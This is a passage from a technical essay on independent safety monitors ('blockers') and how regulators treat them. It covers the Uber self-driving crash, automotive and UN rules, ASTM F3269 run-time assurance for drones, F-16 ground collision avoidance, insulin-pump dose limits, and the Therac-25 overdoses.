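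The Volvo had left the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said this was because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a steady walking pace, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. However, in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed substantially.

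In Volvo's simulation, the factory system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. The larger difference was that the Volvo system would have braked immediately and hard.

The NTSB named the employee's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. It accepted that a short pause may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but found that switching off Volvo's braking without replacing its full capabilities had removed a layer of safety. Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's system active. It also gradually removed the pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.

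### Standards, self-certification and type approval

According to Uber, every system that federal safety standards required remained active that night. Those standards did not then require automatic emergency braking, so disabling it did not breach them. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are voluntary standards, not law. Manufacturers use them to organise their work, and courts and authorities may treat following them as a sign of good practice.

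In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars after they go on sale and order a recall if they break a standard or have a safety defect. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) noted that the agency neither tested nor certified self-driving vehicles before companies put them on the road. A manufacturer's evidence about its blocker may therefore stay in its own files until an investigator asks for it.

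In the EU, a national authority, usually with help from a designated testing organisation, must approve a vehicle type before the maker can sell it. This type approval applies instead of CE marking, so a maker cannot gain a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard. For fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving system. The current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026.

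Many of the technical rules come from the United Nations. Countries in its 1958 Agreement recognise each other's approvals under the UN regulations they apply, and EU law incorporates these regulations (European Commission proposal, 2025). The United States belongs instead to a 1998 agreement on global technical regulations. Each country in that agreement starts its own process to adopt a regulation into national law, and gives notice if it decides that it cannot (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

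### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving under both agreements. Press reports described these as the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles. The version for type approval, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation enters into force at the end of January 2027. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the same date. No authority can grant an approval under the regulation before then. The parallel global technical regulation has no direct effect on American manufacturers until NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking.

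The safety case is central to the regulation. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the case must show that residual risk is below an "unreasonable" level. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* states that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor its vehicles after release.

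The rules do not prescribe a blocker, but a maker could use one as evidence for part of the case. To support the claim that the car stays safe when the planner malfunctions, the maker could submit the ASIL split, the dependent failure analysis and fault-injection tests. But if the blocker reads the planner's own object list, it offers hardly any support for the claim that the car recognises the people in its path. That claim needs results from driving scenarios, or a blocker with separate sensors and evidence that they fail on different occasions from the planner's.

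The regulation also covers the kind of fallback that failed in Tempe. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a system that relies on a person to take over must verify that the person is ready before transferring control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. This suits automated driving because designs differ widely and no short list of tests could represent all traffic. But two authorities might judge the same argument differently, and one might accept a weak argument. Other countries that apply the regulation would then have to recognise the approval, though a party to the 1958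 Agreement can decline to apply the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a guidance document, dated 13 November 2026, that is meant to help makers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules consistently.

### Emergency braking, where the law tests the intervention

By contrast, regulators specify when automatic emergency braking must intervene and when it must not, and a tester can observe the result without inspecting the software. The guarded system is usually a human driver, and the blocker brakes when the driver fails to.

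The US rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024. It requires forward collision warnings and automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians on all new light vehicles. In the tests, the car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 100 km/h, and must also respond to pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness. In two further tests, for false braking, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks in one and between two parked cars in the other. It must not brake itself at more than 0.25 g in either. The rule also forbids manufacturers from fitting a control whose sole purpose is to switch off the automatic braking, except in police vehicles.

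Without the false-braking tests, a maker could pass with a car that brakes at every metallic reflection, endangering the drivers behind it. Uber's engineers were also concerned about false alarms, but they responded by delaying emergency braking even when the danger was real. The standard requires a maker to keep both missed and needless braking low, at least in the situations tested. But the two false-braking scenarios are a small sample of what a car meets on the road, so passing them does not establish how often it will brake needlessly over years of traffic. That evidence has to come from complaints and defect investigations after the car is sold.

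The EU's General Safety Regulation requires all new cars from 7 July 2026 to brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists as well as for other vehicles. UN Regulation No. 152 sets the technical requirements and also includes scenarios in which the system should not react.

The American timetable is less certain. NHTSA's amendment, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), corrected a pedestrian test and kept the compliance date of 1 September 2029, with another year for small manufacturers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, has asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. In *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) reported in April that the litigation, later regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration had left manufacturers unsure whether,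 when and in what form the rule would take effect.

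## Run-time assurance for aircraft under ASTM F3269

Car makers can use a blocker to support part of a safety case. In aviation, the standards organisation ASTM International has tried to make the blocker a route to approval in its own right. Its standard F3269 calls this approach run-time assurance. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes the method as "an alternative to design-time assurance" for functions that makers struggle to certify in the usual way.

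Under design-time assurance, the maker works out what would happen if each function failed and assigns the function a development assurance level, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure would not affect safety. Higher levels require more evidence. For software, engineers usually follow the guide DO-178C, tracing the code back to written requirements and showing that their tests exercise all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this approach fails for neural networks. Nobody can trace a requirement to an individual weight, and a single test case can exercise the whole network while revealing almost nothing about how it will behave on other inputs.

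In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea of guarding such a function to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, in which a simple, well-verified controller can take over from a high-performance one. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called it run-time assurance in 2013. In 2016, Hook and colleagues proposed it for cheap, off-the-shelf autopilots in small aeroplanes. They added that the guarded system need not be a complete black box, so a maker could claim partial credit for verification it had already done. ASTM published the first edition of F3269 in 2017.

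### The parts and their assurance levels

Consider a cargo drone with a neural-network autopilot. The standard divides its design into five parts:

| Part | What it does | Must it be assured? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | The guarded system, here the autopilot that proposes steering commands | No |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data and passes on only what it has validated | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Compares the drone's behaviour with a trigger threshold and selects which function steers | Yes |
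| Switch | Sends the selected function's commands, and no others, to the drone | Yes |
| Recovery function | The fallback, here a fixed turn back towards the middle of the site | Yes |

The last four parts make up the blocker. Each must reach the level that the safety assessment sets, which Nagarajan and colleagues say is the level the guarded system would have needed without the blocker. If the autopilot's task calls for level A, all four parts need level A. As with the checkers in cars, the maker saves effort because four small programs are easier to verify than one large network.

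The switch provides complete mediation as long as the autopilot has no other connection to the control surfaces. The input manager deals with bad data, for instance by comparing the satellite position with the movement predicted from airspeed and heading. In the draft of the 2021 edition, the autopilot's output went straight to the monitor and the switch, and the working group was still debating whether to route it through the input manager first. With either layout, the maker has to ensure that faulty data from the autopilot cannot corrupt the monitor.

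The maker must also show that the blocker covers every combination of speed, height and other relevant conditions in which the autopilot may operate. In each, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a fallback must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If the drone's recovery turn is safe only above 50 metres, for example, the maker must develop another fallback for lower heights or forbid the autopilot to fly there. When there are several monitors, the maker must also decide in advance what happens if they conflict, such as when one monitor triggers a climb away from a hill and another a descent out of controlled airspace. The standard requires a clear order of priority but lets the designer choose it.

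### How far inside the boundary a geofence must act

A geofence is a blocker that keeps a drone within a permitted area. One of the standard's examples comes from the German Aerospace Center, whose cargo drone ends its flight if it crosses the geofence, so that it cannot fly over a populated area.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) legally requires containment for the drones it certifies. The UK CAA's *UK Means of Compliance with SC Light UAS Medium Risk 01* reproduces EASA's text. No probable failure may take the drone outside its operational volume, the space where the operator intends it to fly safely. If the surroundings carry a much higher risk, no single failure may take it beyond the buffer around that volume. The rule also covers failures of external systems, such as satellite navigation.

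Suppose the drone is flying straight at the boundary at 25 m/s (90 km/h). ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), which prints the old and new editions together, splits the blocker's response time into input, decision and recovery delays. Assume 0.3 seconds to obtain and check the position, 0.1 seconds to decide and switch, and 0.6 seconds to bank into the turn. The drone covers 25 metres in that second. With a bank angle φ of 30 degrees, its turning radius is:

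r = v²/(g tan φ) = 25²/(9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 110 metres

A drone approaching the boundary at right angles needs that whole distance to turn parallel to it. With 5 metres added for position error, the monitor must trigger at least 25 + 110 + 5 = 140 metres inside the boundary.

With an 8 m/s tailwind, the drone covers 33 metres before it starts to turn. It then has to turn through about 109 degrees before it stops approaching the boundary, and by then it has moved another 172 metres, 67 of them because of the wind. The margin rises to 33 + 172 + 5 = 210 metres.

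If the maker fixes the threshold at 210 metres inside the boundary of a site one kilometre square, the autopilot can use a square 580 metres on each side, or about a third of the area. The standard also permits a threshold that varies during flight, so the monitor could trigger later in still air or at low speed. At half the speed and with no wind, 45 metres would be enough. But a varying threshold makes the monitor more complex, and an error in the wind estimate could send the drone over the boundary. Under the 2021 edition, any crossing, even by a metre, counts as a failure of the safety system.

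The maker also has to decide when the autopilot gets control back. If the monitor returned control as soon as the drone was 211 metres from the boundary, the autopilot might immediately head outwards again, and control would keep switching between the two. Returning control only at a second threshold, further inside the site, prevents this.

### Who defines the safe boundary

An obvious objection is that this method replaces one hard problem with another. The maker no longer has to prove that the autopilot always flies safely, but it has to know every condition from which the fallback can still save the aircraft. If the maker gets those conditions wrong, even a level A monitor will enforce the wrong limit. The standard provides requirements and advice on setting boundaries, but according to Nagarajan and colleagues, it leaves the safety margins to the applicant's risk assessment.

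The reply is that the boundary can be cautious, whereas the autopilot has to fly well. A maker needs to find a set of conditions from which one fixed manoeuvre works, and can leave out doubtful cases, though this shrinks the area where the aircraft can fly. The manoeuvre is also simple enough to analyse and test. In the geofence example, an assessor can check the calculation with a pocket calculator and the assumed delays with a stopwatch and a flight test.

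This reply is convincing for geofences, height limits and terrain, where the hazard has a known position. It is much weaker for a network that looks for a clear landing site in camera images, because a monitor for that network would have to detect people on the ground, the task that made the network necessary. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that makers could apply the method to sensor fusion as well as flight control, but the general architecture does not supply the rule this monitor would need.

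### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The standard's first appendix uses ground collision avoidance as its example. The US Air Force began fielding such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on its F-16 fighters in 2014. Here the guarded system is a human pilot, who may become disoriented or lose consciousness in a tight turn. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the computer takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

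The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. It therefore waits until almost the last moment to pull up, later than an alert pilot normally would. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit the system with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016 the Air Force released cockpit video of the system pulling up a diving aircraft after a student passed out during training over Arizona. These rescues are strong evidence that a blocker can wait this long and still work, because the aircraft would very probably have hit the ground otherwise. But a count of rescues does not give the rate at which the system fails or the rate at which it intervenes needlessly, and a civil authority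 would want both rates. The hazard is also unusually well defined, because terrain is fixed.

### What changed between the 2017 and 2021 editions

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) was intended for applicants to use as a means of compliance. After industry and certification authorities commented on this first edition, a new working group set out to expand the advice on designing monitors, add examples and compare the method with other architectures. The group also aimed to rewrite the requirements in terms of performance, so that manufacturers could build the parts in different ways. The standard grew from 9 pages to 21.

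The new edition covers more kinds of guarded system. The 2017 edition defined the complex function as software whose behaviour is difficult to predict. The complex function can now be any software or hardware that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, including a car component with a long service record but no aviation paperwork. ASTM also dropped "unmanned" from the title. The standard may now apply to parts of crewed aircraft, and a person may act as the guarded system or as the fallback.

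According to the 2021 edition, following the standard is only a first step. The manufacturer derives requirements from the standard, writes them into its aircraft's specification, and verifies them by other accepted methods. An authority would still have to examine those requirements and the test results.

Perhaps the most attractive change for makers is that they can upgrade the guarded system after certification with little recertification work. But a new autopilot, like the AI controller in a process plant, may trigger the blocker more often. For the riskiest drone operations it covers, EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2025) limits catastrophic failures to one in 100 million flight hours. Suppose that a drone leaving its site would probably kill someone. If the autopilot heads for the boundary once in 1,000 hours, the blocker can fail on at most one demand in 100,000.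 If an upgraded autopilot does so once in ten hours, the same blocker would allow a catastrophe every million hours, a hundred times the limit. The 2017 edition of F3269 warned that repeated interventions in a single flight may indicate that the guarded system is not working properly. An authority that allows easy upgrades would be wise to ask for the intervention count after each one.

### No formal acceptance so far

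Neither EASA nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appears to have formally accepted either edition of F3269 for any class of aircraft. The standard therefore has no official conditions of use. Mike Vukas, an FAA software specialist, co-wrote the paper by Nagarajan and colleagues and supplied the standard's example of a machine-learning autopilot, but his committee work does not bind the agency.

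Both agencies have accepted other ASTM standards. The FAA accepted one on the remote identification of drones, with additions of its own, according to Unmanned Airspace's *US regulator approves ASTM Remote ID means of compliance*. Unmanned Airspace also reports that EASA based a means of compliance for medium-risk drones on an ASTM standard for flight testing. But an EASA-funded review of 47 drone standards against more than 550 requirements found that only 19 per cent of the requirements had a standard that fully covered them (Ducci, 2024, *SHEPHERD D4.3 Final Report*).

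EASA has come closer to accepting a much simpler blocker. In 2021 it proposed a means of compliance with the containment rule based solely on a flight termination system, which ends the flight before the drone can reach neighbouring areas (*Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01*, sUAS News, 2021). In reply to comments, EASA said it wanted a simple solution that manufacturers could use to declare compliance. It removed the word "independent" from the description of the system but kept the segregation requirements.

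For the two highest of EASA's six drone risk grades, the agency's 2025 document is harder to reconcile with F3269. The document does not list F3269 among its references or cover AI, and it advises applicants who plan to use AI to contact the agency early. Under the document, where several parts contribute to a possible catastrophic failure, two should reach at least level C and the others at least level D. On a plain reading, a drone with only an autopilot and a blocker to prevent such a failure would need an autopilot developed to at least level C, whereas ASTM wrote F3269 for autopilots that have no level.

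The same document treats needless intervention as seriously as a failure to intervene. If a termination system triggers by mistake inside the operational volume, the maker should normally classify the event as catastrophic, because the falling drone may kill someone. Under the 2017 edition of F3269, makers were to minimise false triggers for the sake of user confidence and efficiency. EASA's view seems better for a blocker whose fallback is a crash. A fallback that turns the drone round would avoid much of this risk.

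The FAA's proposed Part 108, a US rule for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight, could give the standard another chance. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that makers would show compliance through consensus standards approved by the FAA instead of traditional certification. The FAA would still have to approve F3269 separately from the rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, which was still under White House review on 3 December.

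### How the two agencies approach machine learning

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA began with general guidance, while the FAA began with individual projects. EASA's guidance introduces "learning assurance", which extends the usual evidence to the training data, the training process and the model's performance on new inputs. At first, EASA will accept only models that learn from labelled data before they enter service, and it will not accept any machine-learning component that needs level A or B. A component does not get a lower level just because it is part of a larger system. EASA's guidance leaves open the use of blockers, since runtime monitors are among the methods under study as possible means of compliance.

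The FAA settles new questions in issue papers, which record what a particular applicant must show. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company deliberately chose a level D function whose advice the pilot can ignore. It submitted descriptions of the network, its operating conditions and its training data, along with test results, and the FAA approved a method of compliance. Here too, the FAA gave the network no relief for being only one component.

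The categories in the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) affect which fallbacks a maker can use, although the framework does not mention run-time assurance. With "supervised" automation, a pilot watches and can take over. Vukas's example fits this category because the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls if the first fallback is not enough. With "autonomous" automation, the pilot has no means of performing the task, so the blocker's own fallback must work in every condition the aircraft may encounter.

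The agencies are also helping to develop a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, which had been scheduled for mid-2026. The FAA is concerned that it concentrates on how makers develop a model and gives too little weight to how the finished model performs. The first release covers only levels C and D, because the working group could not agree on guidance for A and B. Makers would gain most at levels A and B from a blocker that spares them from certifying the network. For now, they have to negotiate the method with each agency, project by project.

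## Dose limits in automated insulin delivery and the rules for medical-device software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets requirements for insulin-dosing software in a regulation and publishes summaries of the evidence that manufacturers submit. Aviation authorities, by contrast, still decide project by project how much weight to give a blocker as evidence of compliance.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it as a drug. An overdose causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. With too little insulin, glucose rises and acids called ketones build up in the blood. In severe cases this becomes diabetic ketoacidosis, which can also kill, so stopping an insulin pump is not always safe.

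Many patients with diabetes wear an insulin pump and a glucose sensor. The pump delivers a slow background dose, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals or to correct high glucose. In an automated system, an algorithm reads the sensor and adjusts the doses. Here the algorithm is the guarded system, and the enforced limits on what the pump delivers are the blocker.

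### Caps, suspensions and a wrongful block

The simplest limit is a cap on the rate of automated basal delivery. A comparison of insulin systems by ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators, includes such a cap, with advice to set it at five times the patient's highest basal rate. For a patient whose basal rate is 1 unit an hour, the cap would be 5 units an hour. If a fault held the algorithm at the cap for one hour, she would receive 4 units too many. If each unit lowers her glucose by about 40 mg/dL, the excess would be enough to lower it by about 160 mg/dL, which could kill her if she started at 150. A much lower cap would leave the algorithm unable to deliver much extra insulin when her glucose is high, so she also needs a limit that responds to low glucose.

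Some products consist of nothing else. FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate category for controllers that only suspend and resume insulin. One of them is Basal-IQ, made by the American company Tandem Diabetes Care. FDA's summary of the product, which the medical-software firm Innolitics reproduces, gives its rules:

- Suspend insulin if the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL.
- Suspend it if the software predicts a value below 80 mg/dL in 30 minutes.
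- Resume basal insulin when a reading is higher than the one before, or when the prediction is above 80 mg/dL.
- Resume it in any case after two hours of suspension within a period of two and a half hours.

The last rule limits the blocker itself. Suppose the same patient falls asleep at 180 mg/dL and lies on her sensor. Pressure can make a sensor read falsely low, and hers shows a steady 65, so the pump stops. After two hours she has missed 2 units of insulin, and her glucose has risen to about 260. If the pump stayed off for eight hours, she would miss 8 units and reach about 500, with a real risk of ketoacidosis.

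If the false reading persists, her glucose could still reach about 440 mg/dL over eight hours despite the time limit. The pump can stop for two hours, run for half an hour and stop again, so it is off for six and a half of those eight hours. These figures are rough, and a low-glucose alarm may well wake her first. But if the reading of 65 is true, resuming insulin is dangerous, because half an hour of basal insulin would lower her glucose by another 20 mg/dL, to 45. The maker has to choose one time limit for both cases because the sensor shows the same number in each.

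Patients have also had their insulin wrongly suspended. Control-IQ, another Tandem product, also raises the basal dose and gives correction boluses. According to FDA's decision memorandum, in the copy published by Innolitics, a software fault in Control-IQ's main trial wrongly suspended insulin for about 45 participants. One developed ketosis, a raised ketone level, but not ketoacidosis. A second fault caused wrongful suspensions and wrongful correction boluses. Some participants received too much insulin as a result, but none were harmed. Each fault interrupted the trial, and Tandem corrected both with software patches.

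### What FDA asked for beyond the limits

FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019 as the first of a new device type. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added the type to federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356. The regulation puts these controllers in class II, the middle of three American risk classes, provided they meet a list of "special controls". Makers of later controllers can use a shorter procedure, 510(k), by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but they must still meet the special controls.

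| What the regulation requires | What Tandem submitted for Control-IQ |
|---|---|
| Clinical data that represent the intended users | A six-month randomised trial with 168 people |
| A study showing that intended users can operate the device safely | A simulated-use study with 60 people |
| Safe therapy when a connected device loses contact | Validated communication software and failsafe features |
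| A record of commands, malfunctions, alarms and connections | Time-stamped logs, with the algorithm's calculations every five minutes |
| An analysis linking every hazard to a validated control | A hazard analysis covering the software, the pump and other connected devices |
| A training plan for users and healthcare providers | Training materials, online modules and a follow-up after 3 to 5 days |

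None of the special controls prescribes a dose limit. The regulation requires "risk control measures to address device system hazards" and lets the manufacturer choose them. A manufacturer that proves its cap and suspension rule work has therefore met only a small part of the special controls. This is also true of Basal-IQ, even though it can only withhold insulin. Tandem supported it with a crossover trial in which 102 people completed two three-week periods, one with the suspension feature and one without.

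Missing sensor data are the easier fault to handle. Omnipod 5, a competing system, switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without readings, according to its FDA file at Innolitics. In that mode it delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal dose. This fallback needs no sensor and avoids the harm of stopping insulin altogether.

A wrong reading is harder to detect. The regulation requires safe operation when data fall outside specified bounds, but a false reading of 65 passes any such check because 65 is an ordinary value. FDA therefore regulates the blocker's inputs directly. A controller may normally take readings only from sensors that FDA has cleared under a separate regulation, and the controller's maker must specify how well those sensors have to perform. A similar rule covers pumps.

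The Control-IQ trial shows why FDA wanted data from patients. Participants using the algorithm spent 71 per cent of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, against 59 per cent in a comparison group with the same type of sensor and no automation. They also spent less time below 70. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but the algorithm group had only 112 people followed for half a year, or 56 person-years. With no events in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about 5.4 per 100 person-years at 95 per cent confidence (the upper limit is roughly 3/n when no event occurs in n person-years).

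The FDA considered the trial too small to measure such rare events and decided to order a study of at least 1,354 users over a year. If that study also recorded no events, the upper limit on the event rate would fall to about 0.2 per 100 person-years.

The figures for too little insulin were harder to interpret. Thirteen episodes of high glucose or ketosis in the Control-IQ group met the trial's reporting criteria, against two in the comparison group, which was half the size. Yet home meters recorded 14 raised ketone levels in the Control-IQ group and 15 in the comparison group, so the comparison group had more per person. FDA could not tell whether the difference in reported episodes was real or came from how people reported them, and no bench test of the dose limits could have settled the question.

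### A blocker as a risk control under ISO 14971

Tandem's files for both products refer to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the American edition, summarises the process, in which the maker identifies hazards, evaluates and controls the risks, and monitors how well the controls work. A blocker is one such control and ranks below a design that removes the hazard.

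The maker's plan must include checking that each control has been implemented and that it is effective, as Marcelo Trevino explains in a summary of the 2019 edition. For a suspension rule, an implementation test could feed the finished pump a reading of 69 and confirm that delivery stops. An effectiveness test would check whether patients then have fewer or milder lows. A blocker can pass the first test and fail the second, because insulin already in the body keeps working for hours after the pump stops. A rule that waited for a reading below 70 might work as specified but act too late, which is presumably why Basal-IQ also uses a 30-minute prediction.

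The maker must then check whether the control has created new hazards. IEC guidance on applying ISO 14971 to software covers risks arising from risk control measures under a separate heading. For Basal-IQ, the new hazard is missing insulin, which the two-hour limit controls. That limit brings back some risk of delivering insulin during a true low, so the maker must assess that risk too. The maker can stop when the remaining risk is acceptable, which for a medical device involves weighing it against the benefit to patients.

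Tandem did not add a blocker for some risks in the Control-IQ file. The bolus calculator automatically enters the current sensor reading but does not account for whether glucose is rising or falling. When patients started above 250 mg/dL, five or more low readings followed 13 per cent of boluses if they accepted the automatic entry and 9 per cent if they adjusted the entry or the dose by hand. Tandem addressed this risk with instructions and training, and FDA accepted that approach.

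### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files. The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or convert a powerful beam into X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. In a third position, the turntable held a mirror for aligning the patient with a light, and the beam was never supposed to fire while the turntable was in that position.

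The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. For the later Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

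The last accident happened in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. While the operator set up a treatment, the software ran a test routine several hundred times. Each run added one to a variable, and another routine checked the turntable's position only if that variable was not zero. The variable was a single byte, so its highest value was 255, and on every 256th run it returned to zero. The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, so the software skipped the check and fired the full beam with the turntable in the mirror position.

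The machine paused after five or six seconds and showed no dose, and the operator pressed a key to continue. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He already had terminal cancer, but he died in April of complications related to the overdose.

A test could easily miss this fault. If each press of the button has a one in 256 chance of coinciding with zero, a tester who presses it 100 times has about a two in three chance of never seeing the failure. AECL told users that it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but these turned out to be hours of use. It had also blamed an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, on a faulty microswitch and told users that its repair had made the machine safer. An FDA official later thought the Yakima fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose too.

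AECL proposed to correct the variable with a trivial change to the program. The FDA would not accept software corrections alone, because it could not be confident that no other faults remained. The final plan added a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and an interlock to prevent the beam from firing with the turntable in the wrong position. It also required operators to re-enter all the treatment settings after any dose-related interruption.

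The strongest evidence for those interlocks comes from the older Therac-20. Leveson and Turner report that it contained the same software error that investigators linked to two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, but that its hardware interlocks prevented injuries. An assessor should still check what a maker means by a hardware interlock, because software often controls the hardware backups that remain, as Leveson observes in a later article, *The Therac-25*.

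### Safety classes and segregation under IEC 62304

IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical-device software, gives makers a reason to place a blocker outside the software it guards. The standard sorts software into three safety classes by the harm it could cause: no injury (A), non-serious injury (B), or serious injury or death (C). Class A software needs relatively little documentation. According to the German consultancy Johner Institute, class B also requires a documented software architecture and more testing, and class C adds a detailed design.

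Under the original text, only a hardware control could lower the software's class, and only by one level. Team-NB's *EN 62304:2006* (2015), a set of answers from the European association of notified bodies, discusses a class C control system with a separate protective system that contains software. The control system stays in class C because its protection is not purely hardware. The protective system is also in class C because it takes the class of the risk it controls. A software blocker therefore needs as much rigour as the hazard requires, as checkers in cars do.

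IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) made the classification more risk-based, so measures outside a software system can now lower its class. The Johner Institute's examples of such measures include a second, independent software system that runs on its own hardware, checks the first and intervenes. A monitor inside the software system it checks can reduce the risk but does not lower that system's class.

Suppose an insulin pump has a second processor that cuts power to the motor once a patient has received a set amount of insulin within an hour. Even if the limit were low enough to prevent dangerous overdoses, the dosing algorithm would probably stay in class C, because it could still withhold insulin until the patient develops ketoacidosis. The maker might be able to argue for a lower class if another outside measure, such as an independent return to the programmed basal dose, dealt with underdosing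 as well.

If a manufacturer keeps the blocker and the algorithm in one class C software system, it must identify any segregation needed for risk control and state how it ensures that the segregation is effective. Team-NB suggests showing that other software cannot alter safety-related data, delay the safety function, change its code, or corrupt the memory and registers the two share. This resembles the automotive concept of freedom from interference.

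The Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives an example in which one software component calculates a radiation dose and a second reviews it. The second can catch an error in the calculation, but the two are not separate enough if the first can send a value that crashes the second. A useful test would therefore send the blocker malformed commands as well as excessive doses. The institute complains that manufacturers often omit such tests, and that drawing components as separate boxes in PowerPoint does not show that they are segregated.

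IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that the draft second edition replaces the three classes with two levels, the upper of which covers the present classes B and C. Under that edition, a blocker that moves software from C to B would save its maker nothing. The edition was still a draft in October 2026, and Critical Software, an engineering company, cites an official forecast of publication in early to mid 2027.

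### The EU route

Closed-loop systems measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts them in class III, its highest risk class, so a notified body must examine the maker's quality system and the device's technical documentation before the device goes on sale.

The Regulation comes close to requiring a blocker. Devices that supply substances to a patient must have means of preventing or indicating dangerous errors in the amount, and must prevent, as far as possible, the accidental release of dangerous quantities. It would be hard for an insulin system with no enforced limits to meet these requirements. A system with limits must still meet the Regulation's others, including those on clinical evidence, cybersecurity and use by patients.

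Only one of the two standards, EN ISO 14971:2019 on risk management, gives a presumption of conformity. The Official Journal has cited it, with its 2021 amendment, under the Regulation since 2022. The presumption covers the risk-management process, so a notified body can still ask why the maker chose a two-hour limit on suspensions. EN 62304 does not appear to be on the Regulation's list. Some consultancies still call it harmonised, probably because it was harmonised under the older device directives. Notified bodies commonly treat it as the state of the art, but a maker who follows it has to rely on the evidence rather than on a presumption. Critical Software expects formal adoption of its second edition to take two to three years after publication.

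### Changing the algorithm behind a fixed blocker

Dose limits can keep working correctly after an update to the algorithm makes treatment worse, so getting the limits approved once should not leave the maker free to change the algorithm. Suppose an update makes the algorithm give 20 per cent less insulin. A patient who used to receive 24 units of basal insulin a day now receives almost 5 units less. The new doses never reach the cap, and because the patient's glucose is higher, the blocker suspends insulin less often. Its log may therefore record fewer interventions than it did before the update.

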